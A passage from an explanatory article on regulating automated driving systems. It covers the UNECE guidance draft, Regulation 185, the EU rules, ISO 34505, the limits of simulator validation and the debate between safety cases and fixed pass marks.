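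UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal posted in July, covers cases where a system fails an authority's test that the manufacturer's evidence predicted it would pass. The assessor would send the results to the manufacturer, which would run the same tests. If the manufacturer got the same outcome, it would have to develop a remedy and supply evidence for it. If not, the two would discuss the discrepancy and agree on next steps.

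This procedure protects a good system from a badly run test, but it handles intermittent failures poorly. A system that fails in three of ten runs will probably pass when the manufacturer repeats the test once, and the two sides will then have to discuss a discrepancy even though both tests were sound. Ten repetitions would show at least one failure 97% of the time, so the two sides should agree on the number of repeat runs before testing starts.

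### What survived the September session

The working party met from 14 to 18 September 2026 and sent a revised guidance document to the forum. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum will consider it in November and may adopt it in March 2027. If Regulation 185 takes effect in January as expected, manufacturers could apply for approval about two months before the guidance is final.

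It is less clear what happened to the individual proposals. At a meeting in Brussels in July, the drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes. The published summary mentions accepted changes to the introduction, risk management, reporting and the safety management system, but not the four coverage items or the assessor's freedom to vary parameters. The report of the September session passes on the document as a whole without listing its contents. Neither proposal can therefore count as an agreed rule.

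In a paper from 30 September, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It asked whether the forum should keep, align, simplify or remove the assessment section. An authority can still examine a requirement that lacks its own assessment provision, but two authorities may examine it differently.

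Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to its paper, it is hard to see how such a system decides, to reproduce its results, and to trace the cause of an accident. If a spot check of a conventional system finds a failure at 35 km/h and 30 m, the assessor can look for the component that caused it and then test wherever that component matters. A single large model may have no such component, so the assessor has to run more tests to find the extent of the failure. A second phase of work on the rules will cover end-to-end systems, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

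### European rules and ISO 34505

The European Union already divides the work in a similar way for fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation's introduction says these systems are so complex that the manufacturer's documentation must supplement performance requirements and tests. The documentation has to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The European regulation starts from requirements and tests, whereas Regulation 185 relies mostly on the safety case.

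The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 to let manufacturers obtain approval for automated parking systems in unlimited numbers, with validation through selected scenarios. Parking suits this method better than motorway driving does. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 2 m to stop from 10 km/h, compared with about 31 m from 60 km/h. The system also faces a much smaller range of closing speeds. The scenarios still have to be chosen carefully, because a small child can step out from behind a parked car less than 2 m away, and a set with only adult pedestrians would not test whether the sensors can detect her.

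ISO 34505 covers the earlier step of evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them. It is in the same series as ISO 34502, which contains the examples of a risk pass and a preventable pass. Manufacturers and assessors can use this voluntary standard as a common procedure for turning a scenario class into a list of tests. It does not grant approval, and an authority that accepts the procedure still has to judge the ranges used in it.

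| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Role in approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Requirements and tests, supplemented by the manufacturer's documentation |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, expected in force in January 2027 | Safety case and audits, with confirmatory tests |
| GTR 26 | Established, awaiting national adoption | Same technical content, without mutual recognition |
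| Guidance document | Draft, possible adoption in March 2027 | Explains how to apply both UN texts |
| ISO 34505 | Voluntary standard | A procedure for deriving test cases |

### How far a simulator can replace the track

Running thousands of tests per class is practical only in simulation, so a manufacturer's evidence is only as reliable as its simulator. The new UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible, and technical guidance from the EU's Joint Research Centre has a separate appendix on assessing virtual toolchains (the simulator and its models and supporting software).

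Manufacturers usually check a simulator by running the same scenario on a track and comparing the two. They then use it across the whole range, including places where nobody has made the comparison. Let s(v) be the safety margin in the simulator at point v, and m(v) the margin of the real car. If the simulator never overstates the margin by more than E anywhere in the class, then

m(v) ≥ s(v) − E

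and any simulated margin above E means a real pass. The difficulty lies in the word "anywhere", because track tests measure the error only at the tested points.

Suppose a simulated car waits 0.5 seconds after the other car's first sideways movement and then brakes at 6 m/s². The real car waits 0.7 seconds and brakes at only 5.5 m/s². The simulator overstates the smallest gap by 0.2v + v²/132, where v is the closing speed in metres per second.

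| Closing speed | Simulator overstates the gap by |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.3 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.2 m |
| 40 km/h | 3.2 m |

If the engineers compare the simulator with track tests only at 10 and 20 km/h, they might conclude that its error stays below 1.5 m. At 40 km/h and a starting distance of 18 m, the simulated gap is 2.2 m, which looks safe even after subtracting 1.5 m, but the real car collides.

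In this example the error grows steadily with speed, so one comparison at 40 km/h would have revealed its full size. Errors in simulated perception may not change so steadily. If the simulator gives the driving software the true position of every vehicle, it will show a gap of about 17 m in the middle of the invented pocket, where the real system loses track of the other car and hits it. Comparisons outside the pocket would not reveal this error.

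More simulation can't solve this. Every real failure is either one that the simulator also shows or one that it wrongly shows as a pass, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(false pass in the simulator)

If a million random simulated tests produce no failures, the simulated failure rate is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. Suppose the authority then runs ten random scenarios on a track, and the car's result matches the simulator's each time. By the zero-failure rule, the authority can conclude only that the two disagree in less than 26% of scenarios. The limit on the real failure rate is the sum of these two limits, so it is also about 26%, and another million simulated tests would leave it there. Bringing the disagreement rate below 1% takes 299 matching track tests, as many as it would take to test the real car directly to the same limit.

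Engineers learn more from each track test if they compare the predicted and measured gaps as well as the pass/fail verdicts. If the simulation predicts a gap of 17 m and the track test measures 14 m, both verdicts are a pass, but the prediction is off by 3 m. From several such measurements, engineers can estimate how the error changes with speed and distance, and then run their remaining track tests where the estimate is least certain. This is far more efficient than counting how often the verdicts agree, but it again assumes that the error changes smoothly between the tested points.

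To test a scenario class in simulation, an assessor needs to know the simulator's error within that class. A close match on average, like the crash rate in Liu and colleagues' traffic simulator, is weaker evidence, because a simulator could match the overall rate with too many rear-end crashes and too few at junctions. It also helps to run the same simulated test several times first, because a simulator whose results vary between runs, like CARLA in Osikowicz and colleagues' tests, cannot reliably match a real car.

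### Safety cases or fixed pass marks

An authority can judge the manufacturer's argument that a system is safe, or the law can set numbers that every system has to meet. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, welcomed the UN rules' use of the first approach, called a safety case. They argued that it ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation.

There are good technical reasons for this approach. A robotaxi in a city centre and a truck on a motorway need different classes, ranges and limits. Even for one class, the right limit on the failure probability depends on the traffic. Manufacturers can also tune their systems to published tests. A safety case can cover hazards specific to one vehicle, including hazards that regulators never considered.

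Consumer Reports accepts comparing a system with a human driver as a sound general concept, but calls it insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Its main concern is independent review. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes through investigations and recalls after vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that if the United States adopted safety cases but kept this arrangement, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants NHTSA or independent experts to assess the safety cases.

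In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 79% supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles can detect and respond to other road users as well as a person can. These results show that the public wants demanding rules, but not which kind of rule finds more faults. A single vision test with fixed targets would have the same weaknesses as any other fixed test.

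Mutual recognition makes the lack of numbers more serious, because an approval from one authority counts in every country of the 1958 agreement. If each manufacturer proposes its own reference driver and some authorities accept lenient ones more readily than others, manufacturers have a reason to apply to the most accommodating authority.

Another advantage of fixed numbers is that outsiders can test them, as Olleja and colleagues did with the reference drivers of Regulation 157. If a manufacturer's reference driver appears only in a confidential safety case, the assessor may be the only outsider who sees it.

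The law could combine the two approaches by leaving the choice of classes to the safety case but requiring each case to state its ranges, its pass criterion, its accepted failure probability and its confidence level. Given a claim such as "fewer than 2 crashes in 10,000 cut-ins, with 95% confidence", an assessor could work out how many random passes it requires, check whether the manufacturer ran that many, and ask which exposure distribution the manufacturer used. The assessor couldn't do this with a claim that the system "handles cut-ins safely". Authorities could also compare the numbers in different safety cases and notice when one manufacturer accepts ten times the risk of another.

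The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, is similarly cautious about the new rules. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the federation's Stefano Ammirati calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The United States has yet to settle the form of its own framework. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA began a year of public consultation on new guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. The guidance will be voluntary, so a manufacturer could decline to submit a safety case.
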